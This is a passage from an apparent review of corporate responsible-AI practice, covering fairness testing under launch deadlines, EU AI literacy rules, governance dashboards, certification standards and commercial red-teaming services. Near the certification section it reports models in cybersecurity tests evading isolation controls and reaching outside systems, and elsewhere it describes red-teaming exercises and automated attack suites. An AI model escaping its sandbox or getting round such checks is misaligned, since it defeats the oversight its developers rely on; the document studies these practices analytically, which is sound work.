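The 26 developers described a change in attitudes, which may not have changed their decisions. Vaast mainly studied *moral ambivalence*, the difficulty of choosing when there are reasonable arguments on both sides. A developer can take fairness much more seriously than in 2020 and still not know whether to delay a useful product because it works less well for some customers.

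### Specialists who don't control the product

Low priority and missing expertise each come up in more than 120 of the 161 papers. These figures count papers, so they don't mean that three-quarters of companies have these problems. But the complaints continued throughout the six years in which companies were creating new roles, so hiring specialists evidently did not solve the problems.

Companies lack more than mathematical expertise. Studies from 2021 to 2025 found that some people who wanted to use fairness toolkits didn't understand the difference between disparate impact and equal opportunity. Others understood their results but couldn't explain them to a manager. Compliance staff knew what the policy required but couldn't turn it into instructions for engineers. With generative AI, practitioners also struggle to define a fair output.

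Specialists who have the right knowledge may still be unable to change a product. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so in the previous three years. These specialists often succeeded in spreading standard documents, reusable tools and steps in the release process. They had much less influence over the products themselves, because other teams owned the products and leaders did not always support changes. Product teams were especially hard to persuade about harms that had not happened yet. This is the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, although the specialists were trying to prevent it.

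*Measuring the Immeasurable* (Smith, 2025), the dissertation that includes the interviews with 21 experts, gives examples of how this happens. One expert said that an evaluator could do little without the support of the team that owned the model, and that this team might be interested but ask the evaluator to come back in three to six months. Another described colleagues who sincerely believed in fairness but had competing work that was more likely to get them promoted.

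One of Smith's experts favoured having a separate team run fairness tests, rather than the product team, because product teams have strong reasons to launch quickly. A separate team is less likely to overlook a fault, but it is also less able to get the fault fixed unless it has the power to delay a launch.

The specialists' jobs can also be insecure. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found that frequent reorganisations cut specialists off from the knowledge and relationships they needed, and that people took a personal risk when they raised ethical problems, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, recounts that Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams and defended the decision by saying that people had moved into product teams. Specialists in a product team may hear about decisions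 earlier, but they presumably report to the managers who want to launch the product.

Small companies have fewer specialists. Several studies found that people at start-ups knew they should test for bias or explain their models, but had little time to do so while the company was trying to survive.

### How a deadline turns a test into a formality

A real attempt to test a product can turn into box-ticking because the product team sets the launch date and the evaluators have to fit their work into the time left. Smith's interviews show what evaluators give up to meet that date.

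Evaluators at companies test fewer groups than they would like. One expert wanted to test every product feature against a list of 12 to 15 identity characteristics but had to pick the few most useful characteristics. Evaluators also have trouble reaching the people a product might harm. One expert said that a company can't try a model on 4,000 people from every country in the two weeks before launch. Another expert's team created test accounts for imaginary users, such as a nurse in Bangladesh, to see what the model would recommend to them, though the team knew this was not the same as asking real users.

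Next, they have to choose a measure. Several experts preferred simple ones because executives could understand them and would support the work. Others lacked data on users' sex or race, so they used measures that don't need it. One is the Gini coefficient, which describes how unequally something is distributed, with 0 meaning everyone gets the same amount.

A company could calculate the Gini coefficient correctly every month and still miss discrimination. If its music service plays five artists 150 times each and another five 50 times each, the coefficient is 0.25 whether the five popular artists are all men or a mixture of men and women.

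Finally, the evaluators have to decide whether the result is good enough. Three of Smith's experts said that they didn't set a minimum level of fairness. Instead, they made the model as fair as they could without reducing a business measure by more than an agreed amount. In symbols, they looked for the model m that solves:

minimise gap(m), subject to loss(m) ≤ L

Here gap(m) is the difference in how well the model serves two groups, loss(m) is the fall in the business measure, and L is the largest fall that the company will accept. The invented figures below show how much the result depends on L.

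| Version of the model | Fall in user engagement | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 20 points |
| Small adjustment | 0.1% | 16 points |
| Larger adjustment | 0.6% | 6 points |

The company launches the version with a 16-point gap if L is 0.5%, and the version with a 6-point gap if L is 0.6%. In both cases, the evaluators can truthfully write that they chose the fairest model within the limit, so a reader who doesn't know the limit can't tell how hard the company tried to reduce the gap.

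Smith defends this kind of compromise, which she calls *pragmatic fairness*. Nobody can test for every possible harm, and evaluators who insist on an ideal test may end up with no test. A simple measure can also lead to a better one later. One expert argued that a company that runs out of money won't do any fairness work. These are good reasons to accept a limited test, as long as the people who approve the launch know what the test leaves out.

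Documentation has similar problems. Teams change their models faster than they update the documents, and it is often unclear who is responsible for the updates. Under time pressure, employees fill in only what the form requires. Practitioners in several studies feared that their work was becoming a "check-the-box" exercise.

Specialists may also choose numbers over better evidence because colleagues take numbers more seriously. In 75 interviews with researchers, developers, activists and others, Widder found that some AI ethics work had gained legitimacy by relying on automation and measurement. A specialist with little authority therefore has a reason to bring a score to a launch meeting, even if talking to ten affected users would have revealed more.

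### What regulation wins and what it leaves out

Practitioners in many of the reviewed studies used regulation to get money and attention for their work. Executives who are unmoved by ethical arguments may still act to avoid losing access to a market. Laws can have this effect before they apply. For example, companies wrote policies and created roles in anticipation of the EU's AI Act. Privacy, which already had strong laws behind it, was practitioners' top concern in all four surveys that compared responsible AI concerns.

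The work that regulation pays for may or may not improve a system. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) follows staff at a company who were preparing for the AI Act. Within eight weeks of a workshop, they had carried out three actions:

| Action | How it related to existing work |
|---|---|
| Keeping logs of what the system did | Developers' priorities already pointed the same way |
| Telling users that they were dealing with AI | The company documented something it already did |
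| Writing technical documentation | Staff had an additional burden |

The researchers picked these three actions to illustrate different cases, so the selection doesn't show how common each one is. Logs seem most likely of the three to help someone find a fault, because an engineer can use them to work out what happened. The documentation might help too, but only if somebody reads it and can act on it.

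Regulation can also narrow what specialists work on. Ahlawat and colleagues found that specialists could get products changed by presenting a problem as a legal risk or a defect in quality. These arguments worked poorly for other problems. A music service that almost never recommends unknown artists, for example, may be breaking no law, and most listeners may be happy with it. A specialist who thinks the service owes those artists a chance has no obvious argument. The researchers call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing.

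The 2026 review describes companies that required fairness testing but rarely assigned people who knew how to do it, even in fields already regulated by discrimination or privacy law. The studies it cites for this are about health care and personnel management, so the finding may not apply to banks with established model-testing departments.

*Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports from interviews that responsibility for AI governance was often unclear and that companies accepted suppliers' unverified claims of compliance. A buyer's records could therefore be complete even if neither company had tested the system on the buyer's customers.

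Deng and colleagues want regulators to ask for fewer standard forms and more explanation of what a company did about each risk it found. This would make an empty form less useful to a company, but the company could still write a persuasive explanation for a bad decision. A regulator would have to compare the explanation with what happened to the product, just as the court in *McDowell* looked at how the employer had applied its rule.

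### When a finding changes or stops a product

Practitioners do describe cases where their work made a difference. In a 2023 study, designers and product teams said a Google guidebook drew their attention to risks to customers that they had overlooked. In other studies, staff won support for work on explanations once they could show that customers were asking for it. Some of Smith's experts learned what to investigate from complaints on social media or to customer service. Such complaints can persuade managers that a problem is real, but they come after the product has harmed someone.

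Accounts of abandoned systems are rarer. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) surveyed 28 people who had worked on designing, developing or deploying AI. They described 12 systems that developers had abandoned, 23 that the respondents considered justified, and five that went ahead although the respondents thought they should have been abandoned.

These numbers don't measure how often companies stop bad systems, because the respondents chose which cases to describe. Not every abandoned system is a success for testing, either. The respondents gave a wide range of reasons, and a company may drop a project because it costs too much or doesn't work. The five systems that went ahead are useful evidence because in each case the company continued even though someone who worked on AI saw a reason to stop. But the respondent may have been wrong about the system, and the survey records only one side of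 the disagreement.

The same researchers searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 cases in which an organisation had abandoned a system. The database depends on what outsiders hear about, so it would usually miss a company that found a serious fault before launch and quietly cancelled the product. Such a cancellation would show that the company was capable of oversight, and interviews with its staff may be the only way to learn about it.

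To find out whether a tool or a specialist improved a company's decisions, a researcher would also need to know what the company would have done without them. The researcher can't learn this from the number of companies that use a toolkit or the number of specialists they employ. A company with 20 product teams, for example, could give a new testing procedure to ten randomly chosen teams and introduce it to the others a year later. It could then compare how many faults each group found before launch, how many it fixed, and how many complaints customers made afterwards.

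Deng and colleagues call for researchers to test tools under real working conditions and spend long periods inside companies, but note that getting access to staff is a major obstacle.

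## Document evidence: courses, certificates and governance software

Practitioners often told researchers that their companies lacked people trained to do responsible-AI work. A company can respond by sending staff on a course, paying for a certificate or buying software that records who has done what. The syllabuses, standards and product descriptions are largely public. They show what staff are supposed to learn and auditors to check, but they contain very little evidence about whether anyone then finds more faults.

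### Two courses of about 30 hours

The IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, launched the exam for its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate in 2024. In its announcement, the IAPP (2024) reported that more than 4,000 people had already signed up for the training, and priced the exam at $649 for members and $799 for everyone else. According to IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*, the exam has 100 questions and lasts three hours. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of preparation.

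The current syllabus, version 2.1, took effect in February 2026. Its four domains are the foundations of AI governance, the laws and standards that apply to AI, the governance of AI development, and the governance of AI deployment and use. According to the syllabus, most exam questions test whether candidates can remember and understand the material or apply and analyse it. The syllabus mentions misalignment, interpretability and red teaming only a few times. A candidate could therefore pass by knowing what red teaming is and when a company should do it, without having judged from a report whether a red team tested the right thing.

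BlueDot Impact, a philanthropic start-up that trains people for careers in AI safety, offers a course that also takes 30 hours. Its *Technical AI Safety* describes six days or six weeks of reading, writing and expert-led online discussion. The outline in BlueDot Impact's *The technical challenge with AI* includes about two and a half hours each on interpretability and evaluations. Participants can choose which of four companies' safety testing to study. A participant's notes on the 2025 course, *Technical AI Safety*, list the limits of safety training, deceptive behaviour by models, and the design of tests for a model's worst behaviour.

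| | IAPP certificate | BlueDot course |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Professionals who manage AI governance | Researchers, engineers and people early in their careers |
| Price | $649 or $799 for the exam in 2024 | Free |
| Main subjects | Laws, standards, and the governance of development and use | Preference training, evaluations, interpretability and ways to control unsafe models |
| Assessment | Written exam | No exam in the course outline |
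| Next step | A credential to show employers | Safety jobs, fellowships or a research project |

The courses overlap so little because they prepare people for different jobs. A certificate holder at a bank may know which laws apply to a new chatbot but be unable to tell that its safety test covered only polite questions. Someone who took the BlueDot course might notice this immediately but not know what the bank must tell a rejected borrower. The bank needs both kinds of knowledge, though not necessarily in the same person.

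In its announcement, the IAPP claimed more than its exam can support when it said the credential demonstrates that someone "can ensure safety and trust" in AI development and use. A written exam can show that a person knows what should happen, but their ability to ensure it depends on their employer. The ethics specialists whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had found this when product teams ignored them.

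### The EU's duty to train staff

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide or use AI systems to address their staff's AI literacy. The legal definition, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur quotes in *AI literacy*, covers the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

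Article 4 originally required companies to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, changed this to measures that "support the development of" literacy, and specified that companies don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual.

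The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have removed the companies' duty altogether and left it to the Commission and national governments to encourage literacy, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an account of the negotiations by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The European Parliament insisted on keeping the duty, in the weaker form that became law.

Opinions differ on how much the change matters. Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an IAPP analysis, calls the requirements "softened", while AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes a pragmatic adjustment that kept literacy training mandatory. The old duty allowed for best efforts, so a company whose employees failed to learn would not automatically have broken the law. But it named a result, a sufficient level of literacy, which a regulator could have compared with what the employees knew. Under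 the new wording, the regulator can assess little beyond the company's efforts. It can still object to unsuitable training, because companies must consider what their employees know and how those employees will use the system.

New wording replaced the stronger version a week before regulators could start enforcing it. Commission guidance from 2025, summarised by National Law Review, had set August 3, 2026, as the start of enforcement. Under the same guidance, companies should keep records of their training measures but don't need an outside certificate. A company can therefore comply without having anyone take the IAPP's exam, though it may well file a certificate as evidence.

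### Evidence that training changes behaviour

Training providers mostly publish how many people they have taught, but BlueDot Impact also reports on what participants did afterwards. It says that hundreds of the more than 10,000 people it has trained since 2022 now work on making AI go well. This is more useful than attendance, but it can't show how much the courses contributed, because BlueDot also looks for promising participants and introduces them to employers, and many participants had presumably planned to enter the field anyway.

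The studies of toolkit users add a little more evidence, and it is mixed. The Delft tutorial got newcomers thinking about fairness, but most of them still trusted the toolkit without questioning it. Most of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' 2020 study missed the false ages even though they had a printed tutorial. An employer that handed out such a tutorial could record it as a training measure under the EU's amended rule. Neither study followed people back to work. Practitioners told interviewers that they also learn much of what they know from colleagues and projects, which makes the effect of a course harder to isolate.

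A company could borrow Kaur and colleagues' method to test whether its training helps employees find faults, which attendance records can't show. Suppose it puts a known fault in a practice model and gives the model to 40 employees, half of them randomly chosen to take the course beforehand and half to take it next month. If 13 of the trained employees and six of the others find the fault, the course probably helped. If seven of the trained employees and six of the others find it, the company should look for another course.

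### How a legal clause becomes a green status

*Governance software* tracks a company's AI systems and what the company has done to meet laws and standards. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, puts the market at $340 million in 2025. Credo AI, another vendor, offers risk scores, approval steps, audit trails, a library of controls, packs of policy requirements, and a registry of AI uses, models and suppliers.

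Such products work by translation. The software links a legal clause to a *control*, which is a specific thing the company has decided to do. The control calls for evidence, and the evidence determines a status that managers see on a dashboard. Here is how an invented lender with 200 employees who use its credit model might handle the literacy duty:

| Stage | What the lender enters |
|---|---|
| Clause | Take measures to support staff's AI literacy, considering their knowledge and the context |
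| Control | Everyone who uses the credit model takes a 45-minute online course each year |
| Evidence | The training system's list of who has finished |
| Rule | The control is met if at least 90% have finished |
| Result | 184 of 200 have finished, or 92% |
| Status | Met |

Every entry is accurate, but the lender's control omits part of the clause. The law requires the lender to consider people's knowledge and the context, while the control assigns a data scientist and a call-centre worker the same 45 minutes of training. The status would still be "met" even if the 16 people who haven't finished included all four managers with the power to stop the model.

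The problem here is the lender's choice of control and evidence. The software could just as easily store better evidence, such as a record that each of the four managers had found a planted fault in a practice model during the past year. The managers would object to this test more than to an online course, and some would fail it, so a lender that wants its dashboard to show every control as met has a reason to choose the course.

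A dashboard also can't show a control that nobody entered. Credo AI's product includes an AI assistant that helps register systems and match risks to controls. This saves work, and the assistant may well include requirements that a busy employee would forget. But if it misses a risk, the company gets no warning, because there is no control to fail. Somebody who knows the system has to check whether any controls are missing from the list, as well as the status of those on it.

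### Certifying a management system or testing an agent

Besides using its own dashboard, a company can ask an outsider to certify its work. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an *AI management system*, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to direct its work on AI, not a piece of software. To be certified, the company has to show an auditor that it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and effects on people, reviews its own performance and corrects its shortcomings.

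The certificate doesn't show that any model behaves well. The standard sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum gap between groups. Suppose one lender only launches a model if it wrongly rejects good applicants from one group at most 5 percentage points more often than those from another, while a second lender allows 20 points. Both can be certified if they follow their own rules and keep proper records, and a customer can't tell from the certificates which lender has the stricter limit. Power criticised this kind of audit.

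The certificate is still useful to a buyer who knows its limits. A company that records a failure and does nothing about it should have trouble at its next audit, which is more pressure than New York's employers faced.

AIUC-1 comes closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to testing what a system does, since an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could certify a company without seeing how its agent responds to dangerous requests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also works on insurance for AI, introduced AIUC-1 in 2025 for AI agents, which can take actions, such as issuing refunds, as well as answer questions. The standard covers privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. It calls for policies, technical safeguards and regular outside testing of the agent. The tests include checks for harmful answers, invented facts, vulnerability to attack and unauthorised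 use of tools.

Behavioural tests can miss rare failures. If an agent issues an improper refund in one of every 1,000 conversations, a tester who tries 500 similar conversations has about a 61% chance of seeing no failure. The agent could pass this test and still make about 100 improper refunds a month if it handles 100,000 conversations in that time. The developer may also replace the underlying model between two tests. The certificate is evidence only about the version the testers saw and the attacks they thought of.

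In September 2026 Credo AI added AIUC-1 to its platform. Its announcement opens with an incident that OpenAI had disclosed in August. During internal cybersecurity tests, models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and reached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Credo AI uses the incident to argue for more verification, and it also shows the limits of what compliance records can prove. A record that the test environment had isolation controls could have been accurate on the day of the incident, but finding out whether those controls worked required an attempt to break out.

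### Official guidance that recommends doubtful measures

Companies often look to governments for suggestions when choosing controls. Kaye and Dixon's 2023 review, *Risky Analysis*, covers more than 30 pieces of official guidance and related material from 13 national jurisdictions. Eighteen met their definition of an AI governance tool, which includes questionnaires and handbooks as well as software. They found that seven of the 18 (39%) "mention, recommend, or incorporate" SHAP, LIME or fairness measures based on the four-fifths rule.

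The seven differ a good deal in how far they go:

| Guidance | What Kaye and Dixon found in it |
|---|---|
| Chile's terms for public purchases | LIME as a possible explanation method |
| Inter-American Development Bank's data science handbook | Shapley values for neural networks, with a worked section |
| India's paper on responsible AI | SHAP and LIME |
| Fairness method from Singapore's central bank | The four-fifths rule, Aequitas and AI Fairness 360, with SHAP and LIME in a related document |
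| AI Verify, Singapore's testing software | A built-in SHAP calculation, and AI Fairness 360 in the pilot version |
| US Government Accountability Office's framework | AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance |
| OECD catalogue | 15 entries on these methods and toolkits |

The 39% is therefore a count of references, not the share of tools that give bad advice. The American framework is on the list because it names AI Fairness 360, where the impact ratio is one of many metrics. The Singaporean document that mentions SHAP and LIME also warns that they can introduce bias. Only one of the 18 names the four-fifths rule directly. AI Verify, by contrast, runs SHAP for its users, so a weakness in the method carries over into their results.

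Kaye and Dixon call these uses "off-label", by analogy with a doctor who prescribes a drug for a condition it wasn't approved to treat. The analogy fits the four-fifths rule, which programmers took from hiring and applied to lending and medicine. It fits SHAP less well. Lloyd Shapley didn't have credit models in mind, but Lundberg and Lee designed SHAP to explain predictions, so an analyst who uses it for that is using it as intended. Problems arise when the analyst doesn't understand its settings and charts.

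Some of the review's figures need care too. It says six tools from national governments refer to SHAP or LIME, but its table lists only four, along with one from a development bank and the OECD's catalogue. Its two counts of catalogue entries, 12 and 15, are consistent because the larger one adds three fairness toolkits to the 12 entries that involve Shapley values or LIME. Two of those 12, Data Shapley and Beta Shapley, estimate the value of each training example and don't explain predictions. The sample also excludes most of what companies buy. For commercial products, Kaye and Dixon cite a 2019 study of 18 vendors of hiring assessments, in which three vendors explicitly mentioned the four-fifths rule.

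A trade publication article by Andrews, *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, made the problem look worse than the review had shown. It reported that more than a third of the 18 tools had "critical flaws" and that three explicitly referred to the four-fifths rule, but those three (Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 and BlackBoxAuditing) are toolkits that some of the 18 mention. Much the same process turned a regulator's screen into a legal test.

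### What has been corrected since 2023

After the review came out, the OECD told Andrews that it was working on a way for people to report problems with a tool. Its SHAP entry now has a link for suggesting changes. In February 2026, however, the entry still called SHAP "theoretically sound" and gave no warning about its limits. It also wrongly listed "feature independence" among SHAP's desirable properties, so a compliance officer who relied on the entry would take one of the method's main weaknesses for a strength. Independence isn't one of the three properties that Lundberg and Lee proved. It is the assumption behind their shortcut, and it is often false.

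The way the catalogue grows makes such errors likely. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* explains that software collects popular projects from GitHub and that ChatGPT fills in some of the descriptive labels, which people then review. Popularity is a poor guide to a tool's usefulness, since SHAP and LIME became popular long before anyone had tested whether practitioners could interpret their output. The page also says that OECD staff vet submissions "to ensure accuracy and objectivity", but the disclaimer at the bottom says that the tools are "not vetted or endorsed". Presumably the staff check the description but don't test the tool, a difference that a hurried reader could easily miss.

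Other governments have also kept the methods. In March 2026, the British government's website still carried Nvidia's *Explainable AI for credit risk management*, a case study promoting SHAP. Singapore's AI Verify still calculated SHAP values in June, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy. Keeping SHAP is defensible given how well some versions did in the tests on credit models, but less so without instructions on when to use it.

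Better vetting would not catch every shortcoming. In *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*, Kaye (2025) looked at how organisations had used tools from Canada, Chile and Singapore, and concluded that some shortcomings may appear only in use.

In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 226 published tools for responsible AI. Only about 82 (36.3%) came with any evidence that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective. The researchers counted even a hypothetical case study as a check, so the share of tools shown to work must be lower still. They warn that untested tools can create a false sense of assurance.

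They also found that most tools are for designers and developers, who use them while preparing data or building and testing a model. Few are for an organisation's leaders, who have the most power to stop a bad project, or for the early stage when someone decides whether to build the system.

### What a register makes possible

The best argument for governance software is that a company can't oversee a system it doesn't know it has. Suppose a supplier announces that one version of its résumé screener has been misreading foreign qualifications. A company with an up-to-date registry can find out within minutes which offices use that version, who is responsible for it and which jobs it affected. Without a registry, somebody has to email every department, and the answers may be incomplete. Credo AI also sells software that looks for AI tools employees have adopted without telling anyone. No policy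 or annual questionnaire would reliably find those tools.

Named owners and incident records help in a similar way. If three customers complain to different branches that a chatbot misquoted their loan terms, each branch may treat its complaint as an isolated mistake. A shared record makes the pattern visible, and naming an owner makes someone accountable for it. New York City had no such list of hiring tools, so nobody could count the violations of its law.

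These records cost less than a good evaluation, and a company needs them whichever evaluation it chooses. They are also harder to misread than a SHAP chart, because the screener is either in the registry or not.

A register becomes more useful when someone must act on what is in it. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, whose process Kaye and Dixon describe, classifies the risks of each algorithm and has three approval points. Project leads need sign-off at each one, based on how they have dealt with the risks, before deployment. Chile's purchasing rules are on the list of seven because they mention LIME, but they also direct public bodies to assess the fairness measures themselves and decide which are appropriate, instead of leaving the choice to the vendor. A company could build both rules into ordinary governance software by having it block a launch until a named person who doesn't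 report to the product team has approved the choice of test and read the result.

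## Red teaming as a commercial service

Governance software can store the results of safety tests, but companies still have to obtain the tests. For chatbots and agents, the test is often a red-teaming exercise, in which testers try to make the system fail. AI laboratories used to organise these exercises themselves. Companies can now buy red-teaming software, and larger firms have bought many of the start-ups that sell it.

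### From war games to software

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Defense Department set up formal red teams to challenge widely accepted assumptions.

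The National Security Agency began using red teams in the 1980s to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems. Security red teams later tested buildings and staff as well as software. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or computer security. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that point.

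The work changed as the term moved between fields. The last column of this table is partly inferred.

| Setting | Who tests | What counts as a failure | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military planning | People playing the enemy or arguing against the plan | The plan depends on a wrong assumption | The commanders responsible for it |
| Computer security | Specialists, in-house or hired | An intruder could get in or go unnoticed | The organisation that owns the system |
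| AI laboratory | Experts, crowdworkers or other AI models | A harmful or unexpected output | The developer, which may publish a selection |
| Commercial software | A program that the customer's developers run | An output that breaks a rule in the test settings | The customer's developers, security staff and compliance staff |

When an AI developer ignores a red team's finding, the harm may fall on users or on people who have never used the product. The developer therefore often has less at stake than a military commander, who may lose the battle by ignoring a red team, or a company that may lose its own data.

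### One name for many kinds of test

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers. The exercises covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and the models at DEF CON. The exercises had little in common. Two lasted six or seven months before a model's release, while crowdworkers in others spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Testers with little time tended to stick to kinds of harm that were easy to produce, so harder ones could go untested.

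The papers varied just as much. Sixty-nine covered only harms that people define differently, such as hate speech. Another 19 covered only failures that Feffer and colleagues think nobody would accept, such as leaking private information. Some researchers typed every test by hand, and others wrote programs to search for failures.

Outsiders often couldn't tell whether a developer had fixed what its testers found. The organisers published examples of harmful outputs in only three of the six cases, and none gave the full cost. Testers found problems in every case, but no developer decided against releasing its model as a result. The developers did propose or make changes to reduce the harm, so this doesn't prove that they ignored the results. The researchers also relied on public reports, which rarely cover cancelled models.

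"Security theater" means measures that reassure people without protecting them. Feffer and colleagues apply the phrase to the use of red teaming as an answer to every regulatory concern about AI safety. The 2023 US executive order on AI mentioned red teaming eight times, but its definition did not specify which risks to test for, who besides the developers should take part or what should happen to the findings. The researchers still saw value in the exercises, because in all six cases they examined, testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The paper recommends a list of questions for organisers, including which version they are testing, how much risk is acceptable and who must fix what the testers find.

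Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies start red teaming too late, after they have already built a model, though they don't support this with a sample of cases. They want red teams to begin by asking whether a problem needs AI at all, and to continue through seven stages until the system is retired. Lawyers, managers and specialists in the subject would take part. A red team at a bank could then question a plan for a debt-collection chatbot before anyone had spent money on it.

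That is closer to the military practice, but it would be hard to verify. A bank could hold one sceptical meeting and say it had red teamed the project. The questions from Feffer and colleagues would be more useful to a customer or regulator, who could at least see which ones the bank had not answered.

### Open-ended experts and automated suites

OpenAI has used outside testers for its major models since 2022. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. Staff decide which subjects matter most and recruit people who know them, such as scientists, lawyers or specialists in regional politics. They also choose whether testers see the model with or without its safeguards. The instructions are often open-ended if the aim is to discover new risks. Testers record their prompts, the model's outputs and how serious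 they think each result is. OpenAI then decides whether its policies cover each result, and whether to write a new policy or change the model.

Open-ended testing can reveal a failure that nobody had thought to look for. While testing GPT-4o's speech feature, red teamers found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. Text prompts could not have revealed this, and a suite of speech tests would have revealed it only if someone had already thought to compare the model's voice with the user's.

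An automated suite starts from known failures. Dreadnode's software runs more than 100 known attack methods against a model or agent, ranks the weaknesses by severity and links them to common security standards, according to *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing* (Otto, 2026). With Promptfoo, another testing tool, developers write a file of test inputs and rules for acceptable outputs, and can rerun it whenever they change their application.

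The low cost makes frequent testing possible. Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026) lists a free edition of Promptfoo that allows 10,000 tests a month, and a plan from Enkrypt AI at $149 a month. One person would need about 21 working weeks to do 10,000 tests at five minutes each. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that organisations with less money may be unable to use expert exercises on a large scale.

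Repeating the tests is also valuable because models change. Suppose a bank's agent passes 980 of 1,000 tests in March and 930 in April, after its supplier installs a new version. The bank doesn't yet know what went wrong, but it knows to investigate before more customers use the agent.

The overall score can still hide a serious weakness. If a suite has ten categories with 100 tests each, an agent that passes every test in nine of them and 80 in the tenth scores 98%. But one attack in five succeeds in the tenth category, where a successful attack might expose customers' account details.

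Many suites also use another AI model to judge the thousands of outputs. Suppose an agent gives 20 bad answers in 2,000 tests, and the grading model catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the 1,980 good answers. It flags 18 real failures and about 40 false ones, so the apparent failure rate is 2.9% instead of 1%. A developer has to read all 58 flagged answers to find the 18 real failures, and won't see the other two. In a guide for Promptfoo users, OpenAI (2026) advises developers to validate such graders before relying on them.

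A human expert can consider context missing from the test file. A chatbot's advice to delay a loan payment may suit a borrower waiting for a salary but harm one about to lose a home. However, experts will find some outputs harder to judge as models improve. Ahmad and colleagues expect testers to need more and more knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer in a technical field.

OpenAI combines the two approaches. Outside testers found gaps in the safeguards of its image generator DALL-E 3, including those against misleading images and images of self-harm. The company used the testers' prompts as examples, had GPT-4 write many more, and turned the result into automated tests. A company that buys only a test suite gets repeatable tests based on failures that other people found in other systems, and it may have no one looking for failures specific to its own system.

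Large companies still pay for human testers. According to *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026), Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance works with universities and regional experts. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the start-up Gray Swan relaunched a public contest in October with $300,000 in prizes.

### What red teamers say about their employers

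Even the best tester may be ineffective if managers don't want to hear about faults. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work, including employees of technology companies, outside contractors and university researchers.

Eleven described testing that began only after the software was built, and four described testing just before release. By then, fixing a serious flaw could require expensive rebuilding. One tester said that on the fifth day his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another team found a way into a weather-prediction system that the defenders could not close, because the weakness lay in the system's basic design. Its managers were furious and ordered the team to stop.

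Some testing covered only what the authorities had asked for. Government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion compiled a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms, and an expert on a government chatbot wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. A pass showed that the chatbot followed official content rules, but not that its advice was safe for users. An engineer at an online shop said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, which would be enough to avoid the regulator's attention.

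The testers often had little status. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Few testers drew on research into what users needed, though some did. A team testing a therapy chatbot, for example, arranged for a counsellor to help users who showed signs of distress.

Eleven of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their work. Newer tools may be better. Developers can also run an automated suite from the first weeks of a project, which could help with the timing. But it would not have given the weather team the authority to keep testing, or forced anyone to redesign the system.

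The sample is small, with an average age of 26, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience. The word lists also reflect Chinese regulation. Ethics specialists in the United States, however, described the same pressure from launch dates.

### How the testing companies changed hands

Academics at Harvard founded Robust Intelligence in 2019 to make AI systems robust and reliable, according to *Robust Intelligence*, a page by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors. The networking company Cisco completed its purchase of the start-up in September 2024, according to its *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (2024). What Cisco calls "algorithmic red teaming" is now part of the background to its product AI Defense.

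KMWorld's *Protect AI acquires SydeLabs, forwarding comprehensive security for GenAI and LLMs* reports that Protect AI bought SydeLabs, a specialist in automated red teaming. The security company Palo Alto Networks then completed its purchase of Protect AI in July 2025. Jamison (2025) lists red teaming as one of five functions that the combined platform would offer. By October, Palo Alto Networks had fully integrated Protect AI into that platform (Palo Alto Networks, 2025).

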